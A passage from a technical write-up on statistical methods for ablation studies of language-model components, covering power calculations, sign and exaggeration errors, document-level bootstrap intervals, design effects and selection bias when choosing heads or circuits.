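| Model and layer | Effect (nats) | Wrong sign, SD 0.1 | Tokens for 80% power, SD 0.1 | Wrong sign, SD 0.3 | Tokens for 80% power, SD 0.3 |
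|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, layer 6 | −0.0006 | 26% | 218,000 | 41% | 1,960,000 |
| GPT-2 Medium, layer 9 | −0.0010 | 14% | 78,000 | 36% | 706,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 3 | −0.0013 | 8% | 46,000 | 32% | 418,000 |
| GPT-2 Large, layer 5 | −0.0025 | 0.3% | 13,000 | 18% | 113,000 |

With 50,000 tokens, the chance of a wrong sign at layer 6 falls to 9% if the standard deviation is 0.1 and to 33% if it is 0.3.

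The standard deviations are unknown, but 0.1 seems a reasonable guess. The lower bound of 0.1 at layer 12 is for replacing the MLP everywhere, whereas the gates in GPT-2 Medium used the linear map at about 40% of positions. A gate that picked those positions at random would leave roughly 40% of the variance, which makes the standard deviation at least 0.06. Balogh's gates did only a little better than random. Given one position where the linear map is acceptable and one where the MLP is needed, they ranked the two correctly 54% to 61% of the time. But a few tokens with differences of several nats could easily push the standard deviation well above 0.1.

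The layer-6 gain is thus too small to detect reliably at either possible sample size, while the gain in GPT-2 Large may well be real. Treating the reported gains as the true effects also tends to overstate them, because Balogh picked the best of four gate designs at each layer, which favours estimates that are high by chance.

Balogh also reports a larger effect in the same direction. After fine-tuning, a version of GPT-2 Medium with gated linear maps in four layers had a perplexity 17.3% below the original model's, compared with 14.8% below for an ordinary model fine-tuned with the same compute. The gap is about 0.03 nats, fifty times the layer-6 gain, so token sampling is much less of a concern. However, the two models were trained separately, so the comparison is subject to run-to-run variation, which ablating a single trained model avoids.

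By contrast, *Copy Suppression* reports an effect of 0.003 nats on far more text. Subtracting the token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP lowered GPT-2 Small's loss from 3.047 to 3.044 on 3,000 documents of 1,024 tokens. Even with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error on three million independent tokens would be under 0.0006. The published losses have only three decimals, so the effect could be from 0.002 to 0.004 nats, but its sign looks reliable unless the tokens within documents are strongly dependent.

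An error bar can help determine how many tokens a small effect needs only if it measures variation between texts. The grey bands in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* show the standard error over random sets of heads, with sixteen sets for the loss-based score. They show how much the result depends on which heads one ablates, so a narrow band would not guarantee the same result on other documents.

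### Sign errors and exaggerated effects

Low power in a small, noisy study can hide a real effect, and it also makes estimates that reach significance more likely to have the wrong sign or exaggerate the effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define a measure for each of these errors. The Type S error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

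At 80% power, sign errors practically never happen and the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Power falls to 50% when the true effect is 2 standard errors from zero, and to 10% when it is 0.65 standard errors away. The latter is almost exactly the layer-6 case with 12,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.1.

In that case, an estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 0.0009, or 0.0018 nats, in magnitude to be significant. That is three times the true effect, so every significant estimate exaggerates it. On average, significant estimates are 3.7 times the true effect in magnitude, and about 4% have the wrong sign. The one-in-four figure is much higher because it includes estimates that aren't significant. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the exaggeration ratio rises to about 11 and the Type S (wrong sign) error rate to 26%.

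Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which attractive parents seemed to be 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. The result was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But most known influences change the sex ratio by about 1 point or less. If the true effect were 1 point, a significant estimate would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be 8 times too large on average. Nearly 3,000 people is not a small sample by the standards of psychology, and 12,000 tokens can sound like plenty of text, but either can be too few to measure a small effect.

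Some statisticians dislike these measures. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that the Type S error is conceptually incoherent and adds nothing to existing error rates. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which he wrote with colleagues, recommends testing against a minimum effect and reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant. Gelman replied that the measures help people understand what goes wrong when they select results for significance. He still thinks a design analysis should normally come before a study. The disagreement matters little in practice for a small ablation effect. The critical effect size in the layer-6 case is 0.0018 nats, so anyone who expects an effect of 0.0006 can see that the sample is too small.

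### Setting a token budget from a pilot

The formula for $N$ needs a standard deviation, which a pilot run can supply, and an effect size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar calculation for comparing two models on benchmark questions, where the sample size also depends on how many answers each model generates per question. Scoring a fixed text avoids the noise from generating answers.

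In a constructed example, a pilot of 20,000 tokens gives a standard deviation of 0.14 nats, and the smallest effect of interest is 0.001 nats. Detecting it takes (2.8 × 0.14/0.001)², or about 154,000 tokens. For an effect of 0.05 nats, the same formula gives only 61. That is too few to rely on when rare tokens may matter, but large effects clearly don't need a large corpus.

The effect size should not come from the pilot's estimate. Gelman and Carlin warn that preliminary estimates tend to be too large, especially when they looked interesting enough to follow up. In the layer-6 case, a significant estimate from 12,000 tokens would average about 0.0022 nats. Planning for an effect of that size gives a sample of roughly 16,000 tokens, but detecting the true effect takes 218,000. Gelman and Carlin prefer effect sizes based on outside evidence, such as earlier ablations of similar components.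 They also caution against using the smallest effect that would matter, since the true effect may be smaller. That objection is fair if the aim is to detect whatever effect exists, but the smallest effect that would matter is the right choice when the aim is to find out whether the effect is large enough to care about.

A pilot can also underestimate the standard deviation when it misses rare tokens. Suppose one token in 2,000 changes by 4 nats, as in the constructed case, and the changes on the remaining tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The rare tokens raise the overall standard deviation to 0.134. A pilot of 1,000 tokens that missed them all would give a budget of 78,000 tokens for an effect of 0.001 nats, instead of 141,000. Researchers should therefore recompute $s_d$ as the pilot grows. If $s_d$ jumps whenever a new extreme token appears, the pilot is too short to set a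 budget.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

A non-significant result is weak evidence that a component does nothing. With a standard error of 0.0009 nats, an estimated change in loss of −0.0006 nats has a 95% confidence interval from −0.0024 to +0.0012. Removing the component could therefore improve perplexity by up to 0.24% or worsen it by up to 0.12%.

To claim that an effect is negligible, one first has to choose a margin $m$ below which an effect would not matter, preferably before seeing the results. An equivalence test then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the effect is at or below $-m$, and that it is at or above $+m$. With a one-sided test at the 5% level for each, the effect counts as negligible if

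$$\hat{\Delta} - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -m \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{\Delta} + 1.645\,\text{SE} < m$$

For a result to count as equivalent to zero within a margin $m$, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between $-m$ and $+m$. For the estimate of −0.0006, that interval runs from −0.0021 to +0.0009, so the result is equivalent to zero for a margin of 0.0025 nats but not for a margin of 0.001.

With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a margin of 0.001, this test needs about 86,000 independent tokens to have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is exactly zero. If the true effect is −0.0006, it needs about 386,000, because the estimate must be precise enough to distinguish −0.0006 from −0.001.

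Someone who wants to remove a component to save computation can use a weaker test, because only the upper limit on the increase in loss matters and an unexpected improvement would be welcome. Assuming 12,000 independent tokens and a standard deviation of 0.1, the upper limit at layer 6 is +0.0009 nats, which barely supports the claim that gating raises perplexity by less than 0.1%. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit is +0.0039 nats and the result no longer supports the claim. Balogh's practical conclusion, that gating adds almost no loss at this layer, therefore needs much less evidence than the conclusion that the full MLP overfits, which requires the effect to be below zero.

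A component's helpful and harmful effects can cancel in the mean difference, so a claim that the component is inactive also needs a test of the mean absolute difference. In *Copy Suppression*, for example, head L10H7 was harmful on almost as many tokens as it was useful on. The mean absolute difference is never negative, so the test only has to show that it is below a margin.

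## Bootstrap intervals when tokens are not independent

The standard error $s_d/\sqrt{N}$ treats every token as independent evidence. Tokens from one document usually share a topic, style and vocabulary, so they provide less evidence than the formula assumes, and the interval is too narrow. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, can allow for this dependence if it resamples whole documents.

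### The paired bootstrap

Call whatever the procedure resamples a unit. It could be a token, a document or a prompt. For $J$ units, the steps are:

1. Run the intact and the ablated model on the same text. For each unit $j$, store both summed losses, $S_j^{\text{intact}}$ and $S_j^{\text{ablated}}$, and the number of scored tokens, $n_j$.
2. Draw $J$ unit indices at random with replacement. Some units will come up several times and others not at all.
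3. Use the drawn indices $j_1, \dots, j_J$ for both runs and recompute the ablation effect:

$$\hat{\Delta}^{*} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{J}\left(S_{j_k}^{\text{ablated}} - S_{j_k}^{\text{intact}}\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{J} n_{j_k}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of a 95% interval.

With 5,000 resamples, the limits are roughly the 125th and the 4,875th values. The models run only once, since everything after step 1 is arithmetic on stored losses.

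Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, follow this procedure with 5,000 resamples. They study gated feed-forward networks, a common type of MLP, in 22 models of text and DNA, and zero one row of the MLP's output matrix at a time. They report the change in loss as a percentage of the intact loss. The difference alone is not enough to recompute this percentage in each resample, which is a good reason to store both losses.

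A constructed example shows why both runs need the same document indices in each resample. Three documents of equal length have intact losses of 2.00, 3.00 and 4.00 nats per token, and ablated losses of 2.01, 3.00 and 4.02. The ablation effect is +0.010. If a resample contains document 1 twice and document 3 once, the intact mean is 2.667 and the ablated mean is 2.680, a difference of +0.013. If the ablated run were instead resampled separately and drew document 2 once and document 3 twice, its mean would be 3.680 and the difference would be +1.013. Separate draws would therefore produce an interval that mostly reflects differences in how hard the documents are to predict.

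The same rule applies to more than two runs. In their Pythia-410M study, Li and colleagues compare an intact run, an ablated run and two runs patched with activations from other prompts. Each of their 1,000 resamples uses one set of indices for all four runs.

Pairing can make an interval very narrow. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that zeroing one row in GENERator, a DNA model, raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.754. Keeping the row's contribution only at the first position of each sequence prevented 99.96% of that increase, with a 95% interval from 99.8% to 100.2%.

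### Tokens, blocks and documents

Taking the difference between the two runs removes the difficulty they share, but the differences can still be correlated within a document. Ablating a head that continues series would repeatedly raise the loss in a page of numbered instructions but have little effect in an essay without lists. We can therefore guess something about the effect on the rest of the page from its effect on a few tokens.

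Token resampling draws tokens one by one from all documents, ignoring the dependence between tokens in the same document. Each resample contains almost the same mixture of instructions and essays as the original sample, so the recomputed effects vary little. The interval therefore does not account for the chance that another sample would have contained more pages of instructions.

Block resampling draws runs of consecutive tokens, for example 100 at a time. Künsch proposed a version with overlapping blocks in 1989 for time series, where neighbouring observations are dependent but distant ones are nearly independent. Block resampling suits a single long text, such as a novel, with no separate documents to resample. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer units to draw from. If a whole document is about one topic, its blocks are still related, and an interval that treats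 them as independent is too narrow.

Document resampling keeps all the tokens of a document together, so it makes no assumption about how dependence fades with distance. When all documents have equal length, it also keeps the mix of early and late positions the same, which matters for some components. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, the harm from ablating induction heads grew with position in the text, so a resample with more late tokens would show a larger effect for that reason alone.

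Documents can also depend on each other. Several pages from one website may use the same template, and a corpus may contain near-copies of the same article. It is then safer to resample whole websites, or whole groups of copies, than individual documents.

### The design effect

The cost of dependence has a simple formula when all documents have the same length. Let each of $D$ documents have $m$ tokens, let $\sigma_d^2$ be the variance of the paired differences, and let $\rho_d$ be the correlation between the differences on two tokens of the same document. The sum of one document's differences has variance

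$$m\sigma_d^2 + m(m-1)\rho_d\sigma_d^2 = m\sigma_d^2\left[1+(m-1)\rho_d\right]$$

because a document has $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different tokens. If different documents are independent, the variance of the mean over all $N = Dm$ tokens is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{N}\left[1+(m-1)\rho_d\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. It is 1 when tokens are independent and $m$ when all tokens of a document change by the same amount. Dividing $N$ by the design effect gives the number of independent tokens that would be equally informative.

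Suppose a hypothetical ablation study uses 50,000 tokens, 500 from each of 100 documents. The effect is +0.002 nats, the standard deviation of the paired differences is 0.2 and the within-document correlation is 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99, so the 50,000 tokens give about the same precision as 8,300 independent tokens. The table shows the standard error and approximate 95% interval for each resampling method.

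| Unit | Number of units | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 50,000 | 0.0009 | +0.00025 to +0.00375 |
| Block of 100 tokens | 500 | 0.0013 | −0.0005 to +0.0045 |
| Document | 100 | 0.0022 | −0.0023 to +0.0063 |

The component appears to help when we resample tokens, but when we resample documents, the data are compatible with it helping, hurting or doing nothing. The block interval also includes zero, but it is still too narrow because the example assumes that distant tokens are as correlated as neighbouring ones.

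Even with a correlation of only 0.01, if every document were long enough to measure its own effect exactly, those effects would have a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.02 nats. That is ten times the average effect. A sample of 100 such documents could easily have quite a few more effects above the average than below it, or the reverse.

For the same reason, using more tokens from each document barely reduces the standard error. As $m$ grows, the standard error approaches $\sigma_d\sqrt{\rho_d/D}$, which is 0.0020 nats for 100 documents, and the study already reaches 0.0022 with 500 tokens per document. Using four times as many documents would halve the standard error. If every token takes the same compute to score, it is usually better to take a moderate amount of text from many documents, provided the excerpts are long enough for the component to function as it normally does.

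Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) used over 500,000 income records to test the effects of fictitious laws. The average within-cluster correlation was only about 0.03, yet tests that ignored it found a significant effect more than 67% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. In evaluations of language models, clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which takes the figure from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Standard errors three times as large correspond to a design effect of nine.

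Dependence can also determine whether a small effect measured on a lot of text, such as the 0.003-nat effect in *Copy Suppression*, is distinguishable from zero. With a standard deviation of 1 nat, a correlation of 0.01 within its 1,024-token documents would raise the standard error from under 0.0006 to 0.0019, leaving the effect only 1.6 standard errors from zero. But a standard deviation of 1 nat is pessimistic, and at 0.3 nats the effect would still be five standard errors from zero.

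When per-document losses are available, the effect of correlation between tokens can be estimated from the data. Bootstrapping the same data by document and by token, then dividing the document-level variance by the token-level variance, gives an estimate of the design effect. A power calculation that assumes independent tokens can be corrected by multiplying the required number of tokens by this estimate.

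### Documents of unequal length

When documents differ in length, "the average effect" can mean two things:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_j \left(S_j^{\text{ablated}} - S_j^{\text{intact}}\right)}{\sum_j n_j} \qquad\qquad \hat{\Delta}_{\text{doc}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{S_j^{\text{ablated}} - S_j^{\text{intact}}}{n_j}$$

The token-weighted mean is the change in loss per token of the corpus, which a change in perplexity also reflects. The document-weighted mean gives a short note as much weight as a long article. As a constructed example, suppose the loss rises by 0.010 nats per token in a document of 100 tokens and falls by 0.002 in one of 900 tokens. The token-weighted effect is −0.0008 nats and the document-weighted effect is +0.004. Both are correct but measure different things, so a paper has to state which one it reports.

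The token-weighted mean for each resample must be its total loss difference divided by its own token count. If a resample contains the short document twice, the summed difference is +2.0 nats over 200 tokens, or +0.010 per token. Dividing by the original 1,000 tokens would give +0.002, as though the missing 800 tokens had shown no change. Averaging the two document means in each resample would be consistent, but would give an interval for the document-weighted effect.

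Tzanakakis and colleagues divide total loss by total tokens in every resample. This matters for their smaller text decoders (models that predict the next token) because these process 100 windows of 512 tokens in batches of eight, so the last batch contains only four.

There is also a formula for the standard error that needs no resampling and works well with many documents:

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sum_j n_j}\sqrt{\frac{D}{D-1}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(S_j^{\text{ablated}} - S_j^{\text{intact}} - n_j\hat{\Delta}_{\text{token}}\right)^2}$$

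A second standard error can be calculated by comparing each document's summed difference with the sum that the overall effect would predict for a document of that length. If it differs greatly from the bootstrap standard error, there may be a programming mistake or a few very influential documents.

Very long documents increase the design effect. When document lengths are unequal, $m$ in the formula becomes $\sum_j n_j^2/\sum_j n_j$, the average document length weighted by length. Suppose a corpus consists of 99 documents of 500 tokens and one of 50,000. The unweighted average is 995 tokens, but the weighted average is about 25,400. With a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 255, because half the tokens come from a single document.

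Cutting documents to the same length avoids these complications. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* keeps only documents long enough to fill the model's context, which is 4,096 scored positions for the 3B models, and cuts each one to that length. Each document passes through the model separately. Because the documents are equally long, the token-weighted and document-weighted means are identical. However, the result applies only to long documents, and a component that mainly helps with short ones would look less useful than it is.

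### Batches and repeated prompts as units

The depth-growth study averages its losses over 10,000 documents. These would be natural units to resample, but the study gives no interval based on doing so. Other studies have had to choose among less obvious units.

For text decoders, Tzanakakis and colleagues resample batches of windows. Every text decoder reads 100 windows, but decoders with more than 3 billion parameters run in batches of four, which gives 25 units to resample, and smaller decoders run in batches of eight, which gives 13. Grouping windows at random does not bias the standard error, but it makes the estimate less stable. If they had stored a separate loss for every window, as they did for their DNA decoders, they would have had 100 units.

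The windows do not correspond to documents either. Tzanakakis and colleagues built them by shuffling and joining the lines of WikiText-2, which scattered each article's paragraphs over many batches. An ablation might be harmful in articles about sport and harmless in articles about history, but nearly every batch would contain some of both, so the batches would resemble each other more than separate articles would. The interval shows how the result varies with the choice of paragraphs from these articles, but it gives little information about a new set of articles.

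Li and colleagues face a different problem because many of their inputs are duplicates. Their prompts contain fixed numbers of the letters B and C, and three of the four orderings allow only one prompt per count, yet the evaluation contains 96 rows per count. Bootstrapping those rows in exact arithmetic would give the same answer on every resample, so the interval would have zero width. With bf16 noise, the interval would have a small width that reflects the hardware rather than variation across prompts.

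They count unique inputs, where each input is a matched pair of prompts, one with few Bs and one with many. They identify copies by comparing the token sequences. In the English task, they put a set of reports followed by a question in the same cluster as the same set followed by the reversed question. They give a point value and no interval for a condition with a single unique pair.

Li and colleagues compared their method of choosing eight heads with a simpler ranking, using a score that combines ablation and patching. For randomly ordered letters, their method scored 0.039 higher (95% interval 0.015 to 0.065). For the three fixed orderings, the differences were 0.006, 0.030 and 0.031. These differences are also uncertain, though they were reported without intervals.

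The drop of 8.2 percentage points in accuracy on the English task also has no bootstrap interval. It is the mean of five bf16 runs, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results lack the intervals their own criterion for success required.

Resample ablation adds another source of variation, because the result depends on which replacement activations the program draws. Li and colleagues repeat such ablations 12 times, average the outputs for each prompt and report the variation between draws separately. More draws make the average for these prompts more precise, but they do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of prompts.

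### Few documents and concentrated effects

Document bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when there are few documents. Resampling $D$ units gives an estimated variance of their mean that is, on average, $(D-1)/D$ of the true variance. The percentile interval also ignores the uncertainty in that estimate, which a *t*-interval accounts for. If unit effects are normally distributed, a nominal 95% percentile interval contains the true effect about 92% of the time with 13 units and 93% with 25, the numbers of batches that Tzanakakis and colleagues used for their text decoders. The error can be considerably larger when the effects are skewed.

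Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, examined a related problem in regression. The usual clustered standard errors assume many clusters, and with only 5 to 30, standard tests can reject true null hypotheses too often. In simulations, they used the bootstrap-*t* to reduce rejection rates from 10% to the intended 5%.

The bootstrap-*t* calculates a clustered standard error within every resample and uses it to scale that resample's deviation from the original estimate:

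$$t^{*} = \frac{\hat{\Delta}^{*} - \hat{\Delta}}{\text{SE}^{*}}$$

The 95% interval then runs from $\hat{\Delta} - t^{*}_{0.975}\,\text{SE}$ to $\hat{\Delta} - t^{*}_{0.025}\,\text{SE}$, where the subscripts denote quantiles of the resampled $t^{*}$ values. Scaling by the standard error helps when effects are skewed. If large increases in loss are rare, a sample that contains few of them has a low mean and a low standard error, so the true effect can be many standard errors above the estimate. A percentile interval does not extend far enough upwards to allow for this.

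No version of the bootstrap can draw a document that is missing from the sample. If a component matters only in legal contracts and the sample contains none, every resample will show no effect from ablating it.

One influential document causes a different problem. Suppose that ablation raises the loss by 0.2 nats per token in one of 100 equally long documents and changes nothing in the others. The average effect is +0.002. About 37% of resamples omit the influential document and give exactly zero, and the 95% percentile interval runs from 0 to +0.006. This looks like ordinary uncertainty about a small effect, although all the evidence comes from a single document. Recomputing the effect with each document left out in turn would reveal the problem, because the effect drops to zero without the influential one.

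Tzanakakis and colleagues report a highly skewed bootstrap interval, with models as the resampled units. In each of the 22 models, they compared the damage from zeroing a selected row with the median damage from zeroing five random rows in the same layer. The median gap was +0.88% of the intact loss, with a 95% interval from +0.61% to +111.78%. Most gaps were close to zero but a few were very large, so resamples that contained several copies of the badly damaged models had a very large median. An interval this skewed is a reason to plot the individual values, since no single average describes them well.

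### Errors that resampling cannot reveal

A document interval describes how the computed effect would vary if someone drew other documents from the same source and kept everything else fixed. The depth-growth study shows how much can be held fixed. With 10,000 documents of 4,096 tokens, a standard deviation of 0.2 nats and a correlation of 0.01, which are constructed values, the standard error would be only 0.0002 nats.

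The study's token-loss evaluations use bf16. If rounding added 0.001 nats to the ablated loss of every document, the interval would move up by 0.001 nats without changing width. That shift is five standard errors, so the interval would almost certainly miss the exact effect.

The bootstrap resamples only long educational web pages, so the interval does not indicate what the effect would be in other corpora, such as fiction or computer code.

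The study also trained only one language model of each design at each size. A document interval could show that ablating certain heads hurts this depth-grown model more than this baseline, but not that depth growth itself makes a model rely more on such heads, because two training runs of the same design might also differ. Repeating the comparison at three model sizes offers some reassurance, but the sizes also differ in training budget, and the largest differs in training data too. Only the study's smaller experiments, on artificial languages and image labels, use several training runs per design, and their error bars reflect variation between runs.

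Intervals usually treat the ablation as fixed too. Li and colleagues resample prompts but keep the selected heads and the replacement activations the same in every resample. Their intervals therefore apply to those heads with those replacements, and do not account for the possibility that another sample of prompts would have led them to select other heads.

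## Choosing heads, neurons and circuits from a small sample

Researchers usually ablate every head in a model and report the ones with the largest effects, rather than choosing a component in advance. If they choose a head and measure its effect on the same text, the reported effect is too large on average, even with exact arithmetic and a correct document bootstrap.

### The largest of many noisy effects

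A head's estimated effect is its true effect plus a sampling error. A head can rank first because its true effect is large, because its error happens to be large, or both. The top-ranked head's error is therefore positive on average, even though the errors across all heads average zero.

The bias is easiest to calculate when no head has any effect. Suppose a study measures each of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M with a standard error of 0.0009 nats, which is what 12,000 independent tokens give if the standard deviation is 0.1. If the errors are normal and independent across heads, the largest of $M$ errors, in standard errors, averages

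$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,M\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{M-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For $M = 384$ this is 2.96. The most helpful-looking head would have an estimated effect of about +0.0027 nats and the most harmful-looking one about −0.0027. On average, 19 of the 384 heads would be significant at the 5% level.

Heads measured on the same text usually have correlated errors, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of heads, the largest error averages 2.1 standard errors. The average number of false positives is still 19, but some samples of text produce very few and others produce dozens.

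Even when some effects are real, the largest estimated effect is still too large on average. Suppose the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$, each estimate has a standard error of $s$, and the true effects and estimation errors are both normally distributed. A head with an estimated effect $x$ then has an expected true effect of $x\,\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$. If $\tau$ and $s$ are both 0.0009 nats, the largest of 384 estimates averages 0.0038, but that head's true effect averages only 0.0019. Four times as many tokens would halve $s$, and the expected true effect would then be 80% of the estimate.

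### Correcting for multiple comparisons

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 384 heads, each *p*-value must be below 0.05/384, or 0.00013. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, regardless of how the errors are correlated. The table shows how the threshold and the bias, both in standard errors, grow with the number of components. It covers the 144 heads of BERT, the 384 heads of Pythia-410M, the 1,188 heads and MLPs of Qwen3 4B, and 350,208 neurons, the most that Li and Subramani rank in one model.

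| Components tested | Average largest estimate if no effect is real | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 144 | 2.64 | 3.58 |
| 384 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| 1,188 | 3.29 | 4.10 |
| 350,208 | 4.65 | 5.26 |

Keeping 80% power under the stricter threshold for 384 heads takes 2.8 times as many tokens. Detecting an effect of 0.0006 nats would take about 605,000 independent tokens instead of 218,000.

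Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/384, the next with 0.05/383, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. A researcher who only wants a list of candidates can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05$k$/384 and accepts the $k$ heads with the smallest *p*-values. This limits the expected share of false positives on the list to 5% if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain way.

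None of these methods corrects the estimated size of an effect, and a stricter threshold makes significant estimates even more exaggerated. With a standard error of 0.0009 nats, an estimate must exceed 0.0035 nats to pass the Bonferroni threshold, compared with 0.0018 for a single test.

The number of tests is also hard to count when a search is adaptive. Pythia-410M has 9.4 million possible sets of three heads, but a search that adds one head at a time evaluates only a few of them, and which ones it evaluates depends on its earlier results. One solution is to repeat the entire search on data with any real effect removed. Li and colleagues did this for their prompts with randomly ordered letters by reassigning the labels of the matched prompts and rerunning the search 99 times. The *p*-value was 0.01, the smallest that 99 reruns can give. They could not do this for their other three letter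 orderings, because every row repeats the same pair of prompts.

### Separate text for selection and confirmation

A simpler remedy is to choose components on one set of documents and measure them on another. If none of the 384 heads has an effect, the head with the largest measured effect on the selection documents still shows about +0.0027 nats there, but its expected measured effect on the confirmation documents is zero. The second estimate is unbiased, and one chosen head needs only one test. Testing ten chosen heads requires correcting for ten comparisons, which means a threshold of 2.81 standard errors instead of the 3.83 needed for all 384.

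The selection text and the confirmation text should not share documents, because ablation tends to affect tokens from the same document similarly. Researchers should also choose the ablation operator and the outcome measure before running the confirmation. If they change the set of heads after seeing the result, the confirmation text has become part of the selection text.

Li and colleagues selected heads on 48 rows per letter count and evaluated them on another 96. In the three fixed orderings, however, both batches contain the same prompt, so the heads were evaluated on the same data used to select them. Five runs chose identical heads in these orderings, but this is not evidence that the selection is stable across prompts. With randomly ordered letters, the prompts differ, and three runs chose sets of eight, seven and six heads, with five heads in common.

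They also ran a more demanding test, in which they chose the heads on prompts with 50 and 150 Bs and then ablated the same heads on three other pairs of counts. In the original comparison, ablation had removed 66% to 92% of the effect of the letter count, depending on the ordering. For the new pairs it removed 61% to 84%, with a drop of 4 to 8 points in every ordering. Selection bias or a real difference between the counts could explain the drop. Ablation still removed most of the letter count's effect in comparisons that weren't used to choose the heads, although one of the three, between 0 and 150 Bs, reused the count of 150 from the selection prompts.

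### How many prompt pairs guarantee a shortlist

Li and colleagues also prove how large a sample has to be for the first stage of their search. This stage uses matched pairs of prompts, one with many Bs and the other with few. They score each head by its direct contribution to the difference between two answer logits, then compute the change in this score from one prompt to the other. They average the change over $n$ pairs, rank the heads by the absolute value of this average and keep the top 192.

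Let $\mu_i$ be the average change for head $i$ over all pairs of this kind, $\hat{\mu}_i$ the average over the sample, and $Z_i$ the deviation of a single pair's change from $\mu_i$. The theorem assumes that the pairs are independent of one another and that, for some noise scale $\nu$, every head satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{tZ_i} \le e^{t^2\nu^2/2} \quad\text{for every real } t$$

This condition, called sub-Gaussianity, limits large deviations to roughly what a normal variable with standard deviation $\nu$ would produce. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $M$ heads satisfy

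$$|\hat{\mu}_i - \mu_i| \le \eta, \qquad \eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}}$$

Averaging $n$ independent pairs reduces the noise scale to $\nu/\sqrt{n}$, so the chance that one head's error exceeds $u$ is at most $2e^{-nu^2/2\nu^2}$. The chance that any head's error exceeds $u$ is at most $M$ times this, and setting the product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $u$ gives $\eta$. Multiplying by $M$ is the Bonferroni argument again, so the bound holds however the heads' errors depend on each other.

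With 384 heads, 48 independent pairs and 95% confidence, $\eta$ is about $0.63\nu$. To guarantee finding the true top 192, the absolute scores of the heads ranked 192nd and 193rd must differ by more than $2\eta$, about $1.27\nu$, because sampling error could lower the higher score and raise the lower one by $\eta$ each. Such a large gap in the middle of the ranking seems very unlikely. If the gap were $0.1\nu$, the guarantee would need about 7,700 pairs.

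The same argument gives a weaker but more practical guarantee that any head whose absolute score is at least $1.27\nu$ above that of the 193rd head will make the shortlist. The number of components has little effect on the error bound because it appears only inside a logarithm. For 350,208 neurons and 48 pairs, $\eta$ would be $0.83\nu$, though the scores of neighbouring neurons in the ranking would also be much closer together.

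Both assumptions can fail. If all 48 rows repeat one pair of prompts, the noise scale is zero and the shortlist is exactly right, but only for that pair. Heavy tails can make the bound wider than the standard deviation suggests. In the constructed case where one observation in 2,000 changes by 4 and the overall standard deviation is 0.134, $\nu$ has to be about 1 to satisfy the condition, which makes the bound nearly eight times wider. The theorem also covers only the shortlist. Li and colleagues then cut the 192 heads to 48 by intervening on each one, and search those 48 for a set of up to 12. These later choices add more selection error.

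### Circuits found from resampled or rephrased prompts

A circuit search makes many such choices at once. It scores every connection, or edge, between components, averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages. A tiny change in the data can change which edges near the cut-off are kept. Exact scoring requires a separate intervention for each edge, so researchers often use EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates all the scores from gradients.

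*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026; first released in October 2025) measures how much the resulting circuits vary. It tests GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: naming the indirect object of a sentence, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a year with a later one. It compares circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

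| What changed | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts | 0.561 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges.

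They take the higher figures for new and paraphrased prompts to mean that the general mechanism survives changes in the data better than individual edges do. That reading is doubtful because the bootstrap imitates fresh sampling, so in theory two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 may therefore come from a difference in set-up, such as dataset size.

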